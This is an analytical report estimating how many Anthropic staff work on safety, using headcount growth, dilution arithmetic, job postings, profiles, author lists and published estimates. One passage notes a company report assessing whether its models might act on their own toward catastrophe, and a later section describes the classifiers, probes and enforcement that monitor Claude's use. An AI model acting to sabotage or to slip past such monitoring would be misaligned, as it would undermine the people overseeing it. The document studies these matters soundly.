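| Safeguards Research | 10, from Anthropic's list | early 2025 | one leader and nine members | that the list was complete |
| Interpretability | roughly 20 to 40, inferred | 2025 | probably staff, perhaps with some outside collaborators | that the authors of one paper were mostly the team |

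*Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, and the range for interpretability starts from that number. The lower end subtracts about a quarter, in case they worked elsewhere in the company. The upper end adds the ten engineers Olah wanted, although his post may have come before the paper, so some of them could already be among the 27. The range would be too low if many team members worked on other projects that year. It shouldn't be applied to late 2026, because the team has had more than a year to grow and has changed what it does.

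Even a rough range for alignment would be mostly guesswork. Three teams of ten, the size of Safeguards Research when it was new in early 2025, would make 30 people, but there is no evidence that established teams in late 2026 are of similar size.

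## How fast has Anthropic grown, and what does growth do to the share?

Outsiders know far more about Anthropic's total headcount than about the size of its safety teams. The best figure for the total is about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes from the company's S-1. This figure is more credible than one given to a journalist because a company can be liable for false statements in an S-1.

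Most of the earlier numbers come from press reports. TIME magazine put the staff at about 50 in the summer of 2022. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, from the technology news site The Information, reported that headcount had grown from 85 to 300 in one year, and the site's organization chart of Anthropic dates the 300 to December 2023. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) gave fewer than 200 for late 2023 and about 2,300 for two years later. EconoTimes gave roughly 940 for the end of 2024, but it doesn't make clear whether that number also comes from the filing.

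The last column of the table shows separate counts by Revelio Labs for the nearest quarter ends. The firm estimates companies' workforces from online professional profiles.

| Date | Staff | Source | Kind of source | Revelio Labs' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 50 | TIME | press report | – |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | press report | 447 |
| Late 2023 | fewer than 200 | Kahn | press report, two years later | 729 |
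| December 2023 | about 300 | The Information | press report | 729 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes | press report, possibly from the S-1 | 1,341 |
| Early December 2025 | about 2,300 | Kahn | press report | 3,134 |
| May 2026 | about 3,000 | The Information | organization chart | 4,000 (March), 4,747 (June) |
| September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes | press report of the S-1 | – |
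| November 2026 | more than 5,000 | Nolan | press report | – |

Anthropic had about 62 times as many staff in September 2026 as at the start of 2023. In the last ten months of that period it added about 3,000 people, or about 300 a month. At that rate, it added as many people as its entire 2024 workforce about every three months.

### Why the figures disagree

At 300 new people a month, a two-month-old headcount is 600 too low. The 3,000 in The Information's organization chart is probably out of date for this reason. If the company grew evenly between December 2025 and September 2026, it passed 3,000 around February. The site last updated the chart on May 18, but it may have changed the names without changing the headcount.

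The disagreement about late 2023 is harder to explain that way. If Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 over the year by adding the same number of people each month, it would have passed 200 in July. Kahn's "fewer than 200" therefore fits only if the company did much of its hiring in the last few weeks of the year. One of the two figures may be wrong, or they may cover different people, for example if only one includes contractors. The Information's figure is probably better, because it was published at the time, while Kahn was looking back two years.

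Revelio Labs has the opposite problem. Its count for the end of 2022 is more than five times what The Information reported for that winter, but the gap narrows to about 2.4 times in December 2023 and 1.4 times at the end of 2024. Because the series starts too high and then moves closer to the reported figures, it understates growth. It shows Anthropic growing 6.5-fold between the end of 2023 and June 2026, while the reported figures imply nearly 18-fold growth between December 2023 and September 2026, a difference too large for the three extra months to explain.

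Some of the surplus is visible in the regional figures. Revelio Labs places 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000. Kahn's list of offices Anthropic had opened or announced by late 2025 includes none in Africa. Some of these profiles may belong to contractors or to people with no connection to the company.

The November reports add little to the September number. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) also gives roughly 5,300, presumably repeating the S-1's figure. Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before that article appeared. None of these sources shows how many people joined in October and November.

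Payroll figures can't substitute for headcount figures. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, 486 per cent more than a year earlier. Anthropic attributed a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay to headcount growth. Stock-based pay accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total increase, and its size depends on the value of the shares as well as the number of people who receive them.

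### Which jobs grew

EconoTimes gives the S-1's total but no breakdown by function, so the evidence about which parts of the company grew comes from other, less precise sources.

Kahn wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic was hiring "an army of salespeople, customer support engineers, and marketing professionals" as well as researchers to push the frontier of AI development. Since September it had also opened offices in Paris and Tokyo and announced others in Munich, Seoul and Bengaluru. New offices need managers, recruiters and lawyers as well as salespeople.

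Job advertisements suggest the same. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that the share of Anthropic's open roles in sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 18 to 28 per cent, so this shift seems to happen at any AI developer whose revenue grows quickly. Epoch AI warns that open roles show which jobs a company wants to fill, and that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none.

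For the staff already in post, Revelio Labs has a split as of June 2026:

| Group | Share of staff | People |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 29.1% | 1,383 |
| Finance and operations | 34.5% | 1,637 |
| Sales and marketing | 36.3% | 1,724 |

There is no category for research or safety, so Anthropic's alignment researchers, lawyers and policy staff must all be somewhere in those three rows. Using the 1,383 engineers as the number of technical staff would mean guessing where the researchers were counted. Revelio Labs says Finance and Operations was the fastest-growing group, up 39.8 per cent, but doesn't state the period. It can't be the year to June, because Revelio's total for Anthropic grew 146 per cent in that year, and a company can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

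Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as it used AI agents more. Managers had also come to put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise and the ability to implement things. If the safety teams followed the same pattern, their newer members are on average more experienced than one would assume from headcount alone.

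Together, this is good evidence that commercial staff grew quickly, but fairly weak evidence of how quickly. It doesn't show whether safety teams grew faster or slower than the rest.

### How growth dilutes a share

Suppose a company had D₀ staff at some earlier date, and a fraction s₀ of them worked on safety. It now has D₁ staff. Of the net increase, D₁ − D₀, a fraction h went to safety. The number of safety staff is the old number plus the new ones, and dividing by the new total gives the new share:

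s₁ = (s₀ × D₀ + h × (D₁ − D₀)) / D₁

A hypothetical company has 200 staff, 30 per cent of whom work on safety. It grows to 5,000, and 10 per cent of the net hires work on safety.

- Safety staff at the start: 0.30 × 200 = 60
- Safety staff added: 0.10 × 4,800 = 480
- New share: (60 + 480) / 5,000 = 10.8 per cent

To keep its share at 30 per cent, the company would have needed 1,500 safety staff, 1,440 more than it started with. The share falls whenever h is smaller than s₀. A company that began with a high share therefore has to keep the same high proportion of safety staff among its new hires to maintain it.

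The same formula can be rearranged to show how much the starting point matters:

s₁ = h + (s₀ − h) × D₀ / D₁

The old share has a weight of D₀ / D₁ in the result, which here is 200 / 5,000, or 4 per cent. The share at 5,000 people would be 13.6 per cent if everybody at the 200-person company had worked on safety and 9.6 per cent if nobody had, so the old share can change the result by at most four percentage points.

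This is why even an accurate percentage is a poor guide to Anthropic today if it is old. The next table uses the reported headcounts as weights. Its last column is hypothetical and assumes that the safety share was 30 per cent on the given date and that 10 per cent of net hires since then went to safety.

| Date of the old percentage | Staff then | Weight in the share on September 30, 2026 | Hypothetical share on that day |
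|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| December 2023 | 300 | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Early December 2025 | 2,300 | 43.4% | 18.7% |

A percentage from 2023 is almost useless as a guide to the present. Even one from December 2025 would have less weight than hiring over the following ten months. Outsiders would most like to know h, which Anthropic hasn't published.

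In the formula, h refers to *net* hires. If a safety team recruits 30 people and loses 20, it has added 10, and a team with enough departures can shrink while it is advertising jobs every week. The formula also leaves out transfers between teams, such as those Amodei announced in November 2026, so their effect (m / D₁ for m people) has to be added separately.

### When the share falls and the number rises

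In the example, the share fell by almost two-thirds while the number of safety staff rose from 60 to 540. A supporter could correctly say that the company had nine times as many people on safety as before, and a critic could correctly say that nine out of ten new jobs had gone to something else.

The case for the favourable reading is that hiring more salespeople doesn't make research problems harder. If 60 people were making progress on interpretability, 540 should make more, and the salespeople bring in the money that pays the researchers. Keeping the share constant might even be wasteful, since there may not have been 1,440 suitable people to hire.

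The unfavourable reading is that nine times the safety staff could still be too few, because a company with 5,000 staff has more customers, more products and more capable models than it had with 200, and so more that can go wrong. The company also chooses which roles to add, so its hiring shows its priorities, and in this example a tenth of the new hires went to safety. A safety group that makes up a tenth of the company will also find it harder to win an argument about delaying a launch than it did when it made up a third.

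The right reading depends largely on who the other new hires were. Suppose all the safety staff in the example are technical, and the company had 150 technical staff at the start and 1,500 at the end.

| Hypothetical company | At 200 staff | At 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 150 | 1,500 |
| Safety staff | 60 | 540 |
| Share of all staff | 30% | 10.8% |
| Share of technical staff | 40% | 36% |
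| Safety staff per 100 other technical staff | 67 | 56 |

Here the fall in the all-staff share comes almost entirely from hiring outside the technical teams. The split between safety and other work among technical staff has barely changed, so the favourable reading is close to correct. But if the company had ended up with 3,000 technical staff instead of 1,500, the safety share of technical staff would have dropped to 18 per cent, or 22 safety staff for every 100 other technical staff, while the share of all staff would still be 10.8 per cent. In that case the critics would have the stronger argument.

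Anthropic has reportedly hired heavily in sales, so safety staff have probably fallen further as a share of all staff than as a share of technical staff. This is somewhat favourable to the company. Both shares could still have fallen a lot, though, because Kahn describes Anthropic as hiring frontier researchers at the same time.

AI agents complicate any count of people. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. A company could keep the same share of its people on safety while most of its agents worked on capabilities, or the reverse. But the study also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If checking output limits the work, the number of people available to check it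 still matters a good deal, especially in safety research, where an unnoticed error may be what the team is looking for.

### Keeping a culture through growth

The dilution formula applies to any trait that is less common among new hires than among existing staff, including a strong personal concern about AI risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic's early employees came from AI safety and, in many cases, from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has come to treat AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. But if Anthropic had 300 employees in December 2023, those employees can make up at most 6 per cent of the 5,300. The company's present culture therefore depends mainly on people who arrived later.

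Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five anonymous people out of thousands can't show how widespread the problem is, and people who have left a company may be more critical of it than those who stayed. Their accounts are still worth taking seriously, because insiders notice a change in culture long before it appears in published figures. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was still following its original vision of AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center". This statement of the company's aims doesn't address whether growth has made the culture harder to keep.

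In a speech at the Nasdaq hours before the shares began trading, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. A company can keep a strong culture as it grows if it hires people who fit that culture, and Anthropic says it attracts people who care about responsible practice. Hiring this selectively is presumably harder when the company adds 300 people a month than when it added 20 a month.

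The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median tenure at Anthropic is roughly nine months, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's age and growth rate, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. He argues that so many recent arrivals could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven.

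The headcount figures allow a rough check of Kedrosky's number for median tenure. Half of 5,300 is 2,650. If Anthropic grew evenly from 2,300 in early December 2025, it reached 2,650 in early January 2026, a little under nine months before the end of September. Departures since then would make the median shorter, because the company had to replace those people with newer hires to reach the same total. Kedrosky's number is therefore about what the growth figures imply, but it is the same kind of inference, not an independent measurement. It also covers the whole company, and the safety teams could have a much longer median tenure if most new hires went into sales, or a shorter one if those teams grew faster than the rest.

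Kedrosky also expects a financial divide, since people who joined early may hold stock that has risen a great deal, while recent hires received theirs at much higher prices. He gives no figures for individual holdings. Compton reports a combined windfall of $232 billion for the staff, or about $44 million each on average, but the average is a poor guide to what any one employee holds when the holdings are so uneven. The early employees, many of whom joined because they were worried about AI, probably also have the most money tied to Anthropic's share price. That means they can afford to leave if they think the company is going wrong, but they also have a financial reason to hope it isn't.

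## What do job postings, profiles and author lists show?

Anthropic hasn't published the fraction of its new hires who go into safety work, and the best public evidence of it is the company's careers page. Outsiders can also look at employees' online profiles and the names on research papers, but both are poor ways to count safety staff.

### Counting open roles

Outsiders can estimate the safety share of open roles by copying the careers page on a given day, deciding from each job title whether the role is safety work, and dividing the number of safety roles by the total. Anthropic's careers page, *Join our team*, listed 409 open roles on March 7, 2026. Most titles name a team, so most are easy to classify.

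| Open roles on March 7, 2026 | Number | Share of all 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | 0.7% |
| Interpretability | 3 | 0.7% |
| Honesty research | 1 | 0.2% |
| Frontier Red Team | 4 | 1.0% |
| Narrow count | 11 | 2.7% |
| Safeguards, in any department | 22 | 5.4% |
| Policy | 9 | 2.2% |
| Societal Impacts | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lawyer for product safety | 1 | 0.2% |
| Broad count without Security | 45 | 11.0% |
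| Security | 27 | 6.6% |
| Broad count | 72 | 17.6% |

Sales had 128 openings, which is 31 per cent of the list and nearly twelve for every role in the narrow count. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, found the same share in early March, so the tally is probably about right. It put research at 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

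The 11 roles in the narrow count make up a much larger share of technical openings than of all openings. All 11 were in the research and engineering department, where they made up 19 per cent of the 59 openings. Adding the two software engineering departments, for products and for infrastructure, raises the total to 106 and lowers the share to 10 per cent. There were more than 106 technical openings in all, because the security and Safeguards departments were also hiring engineers.

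Some of the sorting takes judgment. Three of the 11 narrow roles are labelled "Expression of Interest", which usually means a company is collecting names and may have no vacancy yet. Without them, the narrow share is 2 per cent. The count excludes two fellowships, because fellows are temporary, and a posting for model evaluations, because the title doesn't show whether the job is to test for danger or for skill.

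Sorting by department would be quicker but less accurate. Eight of the 22 Safeguards roles were in other departments. For instance, Anthropic lists its *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* job, which involves coordinating protections around model launches, under Technical Program Management. The Security department was looking for an IT support engineer and a campus security manager. Both count as safety staff in the table, though neither job has much to do with making AI safe.

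*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, uses different categories for job openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its author used Claude to sort the listings. The post counts alignment and interpretability as research, and its safety category combines AI safety with trust and safety and ordinary security engineering. It also puts about 40 per cent of Anthropic's openings in sales, compared with 31 per cent in the March tally. Most of the difference comes from marketing, which the post counts as sales; adding the 23 marketing roles to sales in the March tally raises the share to 37 per cent.

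*AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a tracker of jobs at AI safety organizations, leaves Anthropic out of its main sample because "most of its roles aren't safety work". The main sample has only 69 roles, and Anthropic's full list would have far outnumbered them.

By April 23 the careers page had grown to 436 roles. The narrow count had fallen by two to 9, and the broad count was about 63. The April list had no policy or recruiting roles. With those roles left out of the March figures too, the narrow share fell from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent and the broad share from about 16 to 14 per cent. The drop of two roles in the narrow count could easily be chance. The growth in sales openings, from 128 to 155, is less likely to be. Safeguards openings also rose, from 22 to 26.

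### From notices to hires

A careers page measures a flow, and it does so indirectly. The number of notices on it depends on how many people the company hires, how many of them each notice brings in, and how long the notice stays up:

open notices = (hires per month / hires per notice) × months each notice stays up

Suppose a company hires 100 people a month, 10 of them for safety. Each posting for the other 90 jobs brings in one person and stays up for two months, so 180 of these postings are always up. The share of all postings that are for safety then depends on how many people each safety posting brings in and how long it stays up.

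| Hypothetical safety notices | Open safety notices | Share of the page | Share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hires each, up for four months | 8 | 4% | 10% |
| One hire each, up for two months | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| One hire each, up for six months | 60 | 25% | 10% |

Anthropic's research job postings stay up for a long time. All nine narrow roles on the April list were also there in March, under the same or nearly the same titles, and Anthropic was already advertising for Alignment Science in January. Anthropic may be using each posting to hire continually, in which case the page understates safety hiring. Or the jobs may be hard to fill, so that the same few vacancies stay listed for months and the page overstates safety hiring.

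The job titles support the first explanation. A posting for "Research Engineer, Interpretability" could cover any number of positions, and Olah wanted about ten engineers for that team at once. Many sales postings appear to be for one position, such as the account executive who would sell to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. So the narrow share of actual hires was probably higher than the 2 or 3 per cent on the page, though it's impossible to tell from the titles how much higher.

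The total number of postings is also uncertain. Revelio Labs reports 954 active postings for Anthropic in 2026, about twice as many as Anthropic's own list had in either month. Job boards often repeat a role for each city, which may explain the gap. Revelio also counted 2,532 new postings in the first half of the year, while its estimate of Anthropic's staff rose by 1,613, or about 1.6 postings for each person added. This average can't be applied to the research postings, which seem to work differently from the rest.

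With those reservations, the page can be used to estimate safety hiring roughly. Anthropic added roughly 3,000 people between December 2025 and September 2026. If they joined in the same proportions as the March and April openings, about 60 to 80 would fall in the narrow count and 430 to 530 in the broad one. Without Security, the broad figure is 270 to 330. The narrow estimate is more likely to be too low than too high because of the standing notices.

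It also covers only people hired through the careers page. *Three AI Labs* warns that postings miss internal moves, staff who join through acquisitions, and jobs filled through private contacts. Internal moves matter a great deal here, because the more than 100 technical staff whom Amodei described as moving in November 2026 outnumber all 72 safety openings listed that March, and their moves would not have appeared on the careers page.

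### Professional profiles

The second method starts with everyone who lists Anthropic as their current employer on a site such as LinkedIn. The researcher searches their job titles and descriptions for words like "alignment", "interpretability" or "trust and safety", then divides the number of matching profiles by the total.

Anthropic's job titles often don't show who works on safety. According to *Join the team making AI safe*, a 2025 version of Anthropic's careers page, the company gives its research and engineering hires the same title, Member of Technical Staff. Someone who studies deception in models and someone who makes chips run faster can therefore have identical profiles unless they add a description.

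Employees' backgrounds don't help much either in identifying who works on safety. Anthropic tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that about half its technical staff had no previous experience with machine learning, and that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. A physicist who joined last year could be on many different teams.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, including 500 who work on safety, and 300 of those 500 have only the generic title. The search finds the other 200, so the safety share comes out at 4 per cent instead of 10. If another 500 profiles belong to contractors, former employees or strangers, the total rises to 5,500 and the share drops to 3.6 per cent.

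A keyword search of profiles would undercount some safety teams more than others. Many of the Safeguards jobs on the careers page have descriptive titles, such as Safeguards Analyst, Account Abuse, and people who hold them may well copy those titles into their profiles. The search would find many of these analysts and miss most alignment researchers. A reader might then conclude that Anthropic's safety staff mostly police misuse, when the results reflect only that those staff have clearer job titles.

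Missing and outdated profiles also cause errors. Security staff have a professional reason to say little about where they work. People who leave may not update their profiles for months, and some of the 200-odd fellows may still list Anthropic as an employer. According to EconoTimes, Kedrosky estimates the median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, which suggests that a set of profiles goes out of date quickly. Even an accurate profile may not show a move into safety work, because an engineer who switched from capability work to alignment in November 2026 could remain a Member of Technical Staff throughout.

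Most of these errors make the estimated safety share too low, but one makes it too high, because people who care about AI safety may mention it in their profiles whatever their job is.

No published count based on employee profiles, including Revelio Labs', gives the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety. A better study would use profiles only to list staff, then ask a random sample of them which team they were on. Many would presumably decline to answer, and those who replied might not be typical.

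### Author lists

A safety paper's author list at least shows who did some safety work. One can pick a set of these papers, list their authors, remove duplicates and anyone outside Anthropic, and treat the rest as safety staff.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The main report has four authors, Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky, who judged the risk very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report inside the company, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed it from outside.

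Anthropic labels the two reviews, so staff are easy to separate from outsiders. The staff count is four, or six with the internal reviewers. It excludes METR's reviewers, who also did safety work but are not Anthropic staff.

*Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had four times as many people working on interpretability as on sabotage risk. A risk report needs a few people to weigh evidence that many others produced, while a paper from a large interpretability project lists the people who built the tools and ran the experiments. The 27 are also harder to sort into staff and outsiders, because the reference list that names them doesn't give their employers.

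Filtering an author list by profession wouldn't give an accurate count of safety staff. Anthropic tells applicants that engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors. Some of those engineers may work on safety all year, while others may have helped for a month and gone back to building products. Counting names gives both the same weight, so it overcounts occasional contributors.

The method also misses everyone who doesn't publish. Safeguards analysts and security engineers probably write few papers, and even alignment researchers may work on training methods that the company doesn't publish. Hiring has widened the gap, since more than half of the staff Anthropic had in September 2026 joined after the sabotage report came out in October 2025.

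LLMpeople's *Anthropic*, a page in an online directory based on published AI reports, lists only 134 people, about 2.5 per cent of the company's September 2026 staff. They aren't all safety researchers, so it is a coincidence that this figure is close to the narrow share of job openings. The entry for Amanda Askell, an alignment researcher and philosopher, lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as employers, though Askell no longer works at OpenAI. Adding up the directory's company pages would probably count such people twice.

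Lists organized by research topic are even looser. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers the use of simple interpretability tools on practical safety problems, and its "some names" include Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers. Both have presumably contributed to the subject, but Amodei's main job is running Anthropic, and Chalmers is not on the interpretability team.

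An outsider could estimate the total number of safety staff by combining two of these methods. Suppose 60 people mention safety work in their profiles, 80 appear on safety papers, and 30 do both. Half of the people who mention safety work in their profiles also appear on papers. If the same is true of all safety staff, the total is 80 / 0.5 = 160. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them appear in a second catch.

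The calculation assumes that having an informative profile and writing papers are unrelated. At Anthropic they are almost certainly related, since people who publish have more reason to keep a detailed profile. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 160 would be closer to a minimum. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for Anthropic.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure the safety share of AI companies' research by counting papers instead of people. Its author is confident that the measurement is accurate but doubts that it has much to do with what people care about. That doubt is reasonable, because a company has commercial reasons to keep its capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide its safety research. If a fifth of a company's research papers were about safety, and it published all of those but only half of the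 others, the safety share would appear to be a third.

### Published estimates

Several people have put numbers on safety staff, using some mixture of these methods and their own judgment.

| Estimate | Date | People | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally of AI safety organizations | 2025 | 40 full-time equivalents | technical safety staff at Anthropic |
| Longterm Wiki | December 2025 | 265, range 200 to 330 | "safety researchers" at Anthropic |
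| Olson, as Mentat reports it | March 2026 | about 373 | full-time safety staff at four companies together |
| Anthropic, as Axios reports it | July 2026 | "hundreds" | employees dedicated to safety |

The first figure is 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, listed under interpretability. It comes from an attempt to measure the whole field, which found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety worldwide, including 30 at Google DeepMind. The author found organizations with the help of an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For large companies, the author relied partly on research agendas and published work, and tried to include only teams that worked on safety full time.

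Readers were surprised that the numbers for these two companies were so small, and the author agreed that they might be too low. One reader who worked at a listed research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, while the tally counted 10. If Anthropic's figure is off by a similar factor, it should be about 70. One correction is weak evidence for adjusting other figures, but an undercount is to be expected because websites and papers show only some of the people on a team. The tally of non-technical staff covers OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, so it doesn't help with a broader count of Anthropic's safety staff.

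*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the yearly review of the field, is more cautious about staff numbers. It organizes about 800 links from a year of alignment papers, forum posts and Twitter. It says its writers aren't specialists in most of the subject and spent only about two hours on each entry. That wouldn't have been enough time to produce a good headcount. Its online table lists 21 papers for Anthropic and leaves the number of full-time equivalents blank.

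In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made "a rough estimate" of how AI companies staff safety and wrote that all the safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. The numbers come from Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, which reports about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Mentat notes that Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear and that the counting method is undisclosed.

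The 3.4 per cent figure is an average, not an estimate for Anthropic. Mentat mentions reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson used those figures, about 170 people are left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Anthropic had roughly 3,300 staff by then, assuming steady growth since December, so even if all 170 worked there, they would make up only about 5 per cent of its staff. Olson may have used other figures for OpenAI and xAI, which would invalidate this calculation.

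Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), a July article about 32 openings for people to prevent the misuse of Claude, reports that Anthropic says it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety. This is the nearest thing to a company headcount for safety staff, but "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 900. That would be between 4 and 20 per cent of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 4,500 in mid-July, again assuming steady growth.

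The wording also doesn't make clear which teams the figure covers. Axios gives it while discussing safety analysts who stress-test models, which suggests that it includes Safeguards, perhaps as the largest part. The figure is fairly consistent with the job postings, which imply that Anthropic added a few hundred people in the broad count between December and September, even without Security. It would be much harder to reconcile with the narrow count, unless the research postings were each filling far more than one position.

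Olson and Anthropic don't necessarily disagree. Olson could have reached a number below 170 in March by counting mainly researchers, and Anthropic could honestly have said "hundreds" in July if it included its enforcement staff.

### The Longterm Wiki figure

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 265 safety researchers at Anthropic for December 2025, with a range of 200 to 330 and the note "no published source". This is the most precise number in the table but the least trustworthy. The midpoint of the range is exactly 265, so someone probably guessed two round numbers and averaged them rather than counting people.

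The site describes the range as about 20–30 per cent of technical staff. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the time, and against that total the same range is 9–14 per cent:

200 / 2,300 = 8.7% and 330 / 2,300 = 14.3%

The two percentages can both be right. If 200 people are 20 per cent of technical staff, there were 1,000 technical staff, and if 330 are 30 per cent, there were 1,100. Either total would be a bit under half the company, which is plausible. But people who repeat the statistic are likely to leave out "technical staff", which turns it into a claim that up to 30 per cent of Anthropic works on safety, twice what the site's numbers support.

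The note about the missing source is just as easy to lose. A writer might copy 265 into a table and cite the wiki. Another might then cite the table, and a chatbot that draws on both may give the number with no source. A reader could then find 265 in three places that all depend on the same guess. Longterm Wiki acknowledged that its figure was weak, but a reader would have to go back to the original page to learn that.

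## Should safeguards staff be counted?

Published estimates of Anthropic's safety staff range from 40 people to "hundreds", which is the company's own figure. Much of that gap could come from Safeguards, the team that polices the use of Claude, because some estimators tried to count only researchers, while Anthropic probably counted other staff too.

Anthropic hasn't published a headcount for Safeguards. The "hundreds" it mentioned to Axios in July 2026 covers everyone it regards as dedicated to safety. The ten people it named in 2025 belong to Safeguards Research, which Anthropic describes as working closely with a "broader Safeguards organization" of unstated size. That broader group may be large or growing, since Anthropic's careers page in March 2026 listed twice as many openings for Safeguards as for alignment, interpretability and similar research combined.

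### What Safeguards staff do

Some safeguards staff write the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, on subjects from child safety to elections. To find weak points in the policy, Anthropic has outside experts in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health help test the model with difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used this kind of testing to examine when Claude might give outdated voting information, and added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source. Staff also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support organization, on how Claude should talk to people about self-harm without simply refusing.

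Others build the classifiers that check conversations for forbidden content. Dave Orr, the head of Safeguards, described this work in a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. The team ran classifiers and probes (small detectors that typically read a model's internal activity) on every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus. Orr called this a hard modelling problem because a biology student and a would-be poisoner can ask similar questions, and legitimate security testing can look like an attack. The engineers therefore combine the user's request, Claude's answer and information about the account. They also have to keep computing costs down and avoid blocking harmless requests while checking trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

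When a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop the answer. Enforcement staff can warn the user or close the account. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early description of this work, said that human reviewers decided difficult cases and regularly audited the classifiers. Safeguards also blocks fraudulent sign-ups and compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

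Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. A propaganda campaign might consist of a thousand harmless-looking requests for short posts. Safeguards has Claude summarize each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to find accounts with a suspicious pattern. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a specialist team investigates the serious cases, tries to identify who is behind them, bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve the classifiers. It shares some of the results with governments.

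Safeguards work can also become part of the product. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way for business customers to spot misuse spread over many requests. The product is meant for customers with zero-retention agreements, and their conversation data stays in their own cloud. An engineer on this project helps both to prevent misuse and to sell Claude to companies with strict privacy rules.

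### The weapons specialists hired in 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic was looking for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported that the job paid $245,000 to $285,000. It also reported that applicants needed knowledge of dirty bombs and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) notes that OpenAI had a similar job open.

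A larger round of 32 openings followed in July. Axios introduced them as jobs to stop people from using AI to build weapons, but the specialities it listed include financial scams and cybercrime, so fewer than 32 were for weapons specialists. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the openings it filled. A spokesperson said the job titles named specific harms because this helped the company recruit people with the right expertise.

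Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) describes the work best. The analyst reads real conversations and decides, often quickly, whether someone is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt to cause harm. The analyst also documents evidence, designs automated review systems and takes turns on call. Anthropic wanted a physics or nuclear-related degree, relevant professional experience, or both. It also required experience in trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform.

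Because the job has this mix of requirements, people can reasonably disagree about whether to count it as safety work. Few social networks need expertise in nuclear physics to review posts, but a moderator at any of them would recognize the daily routine of monitoring, triage and escalation.

### Why they might belong in the count

The simplest reason to count safeguards staff is that misuse is one of the main ways AI could do enormous harm. Amodei treats misuse as a separate danger from losing control of a model, writing that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on careful training, seeing what happens inside the model and being willing to hold it back. In an earlier essay, which Axios quotes, Amodei warned of a serious risk of a biological attack with potentially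 millions of casualties. Someone who takes that warning seriously would find it hard to deny that the people trying to prevent such an attack work on safety.

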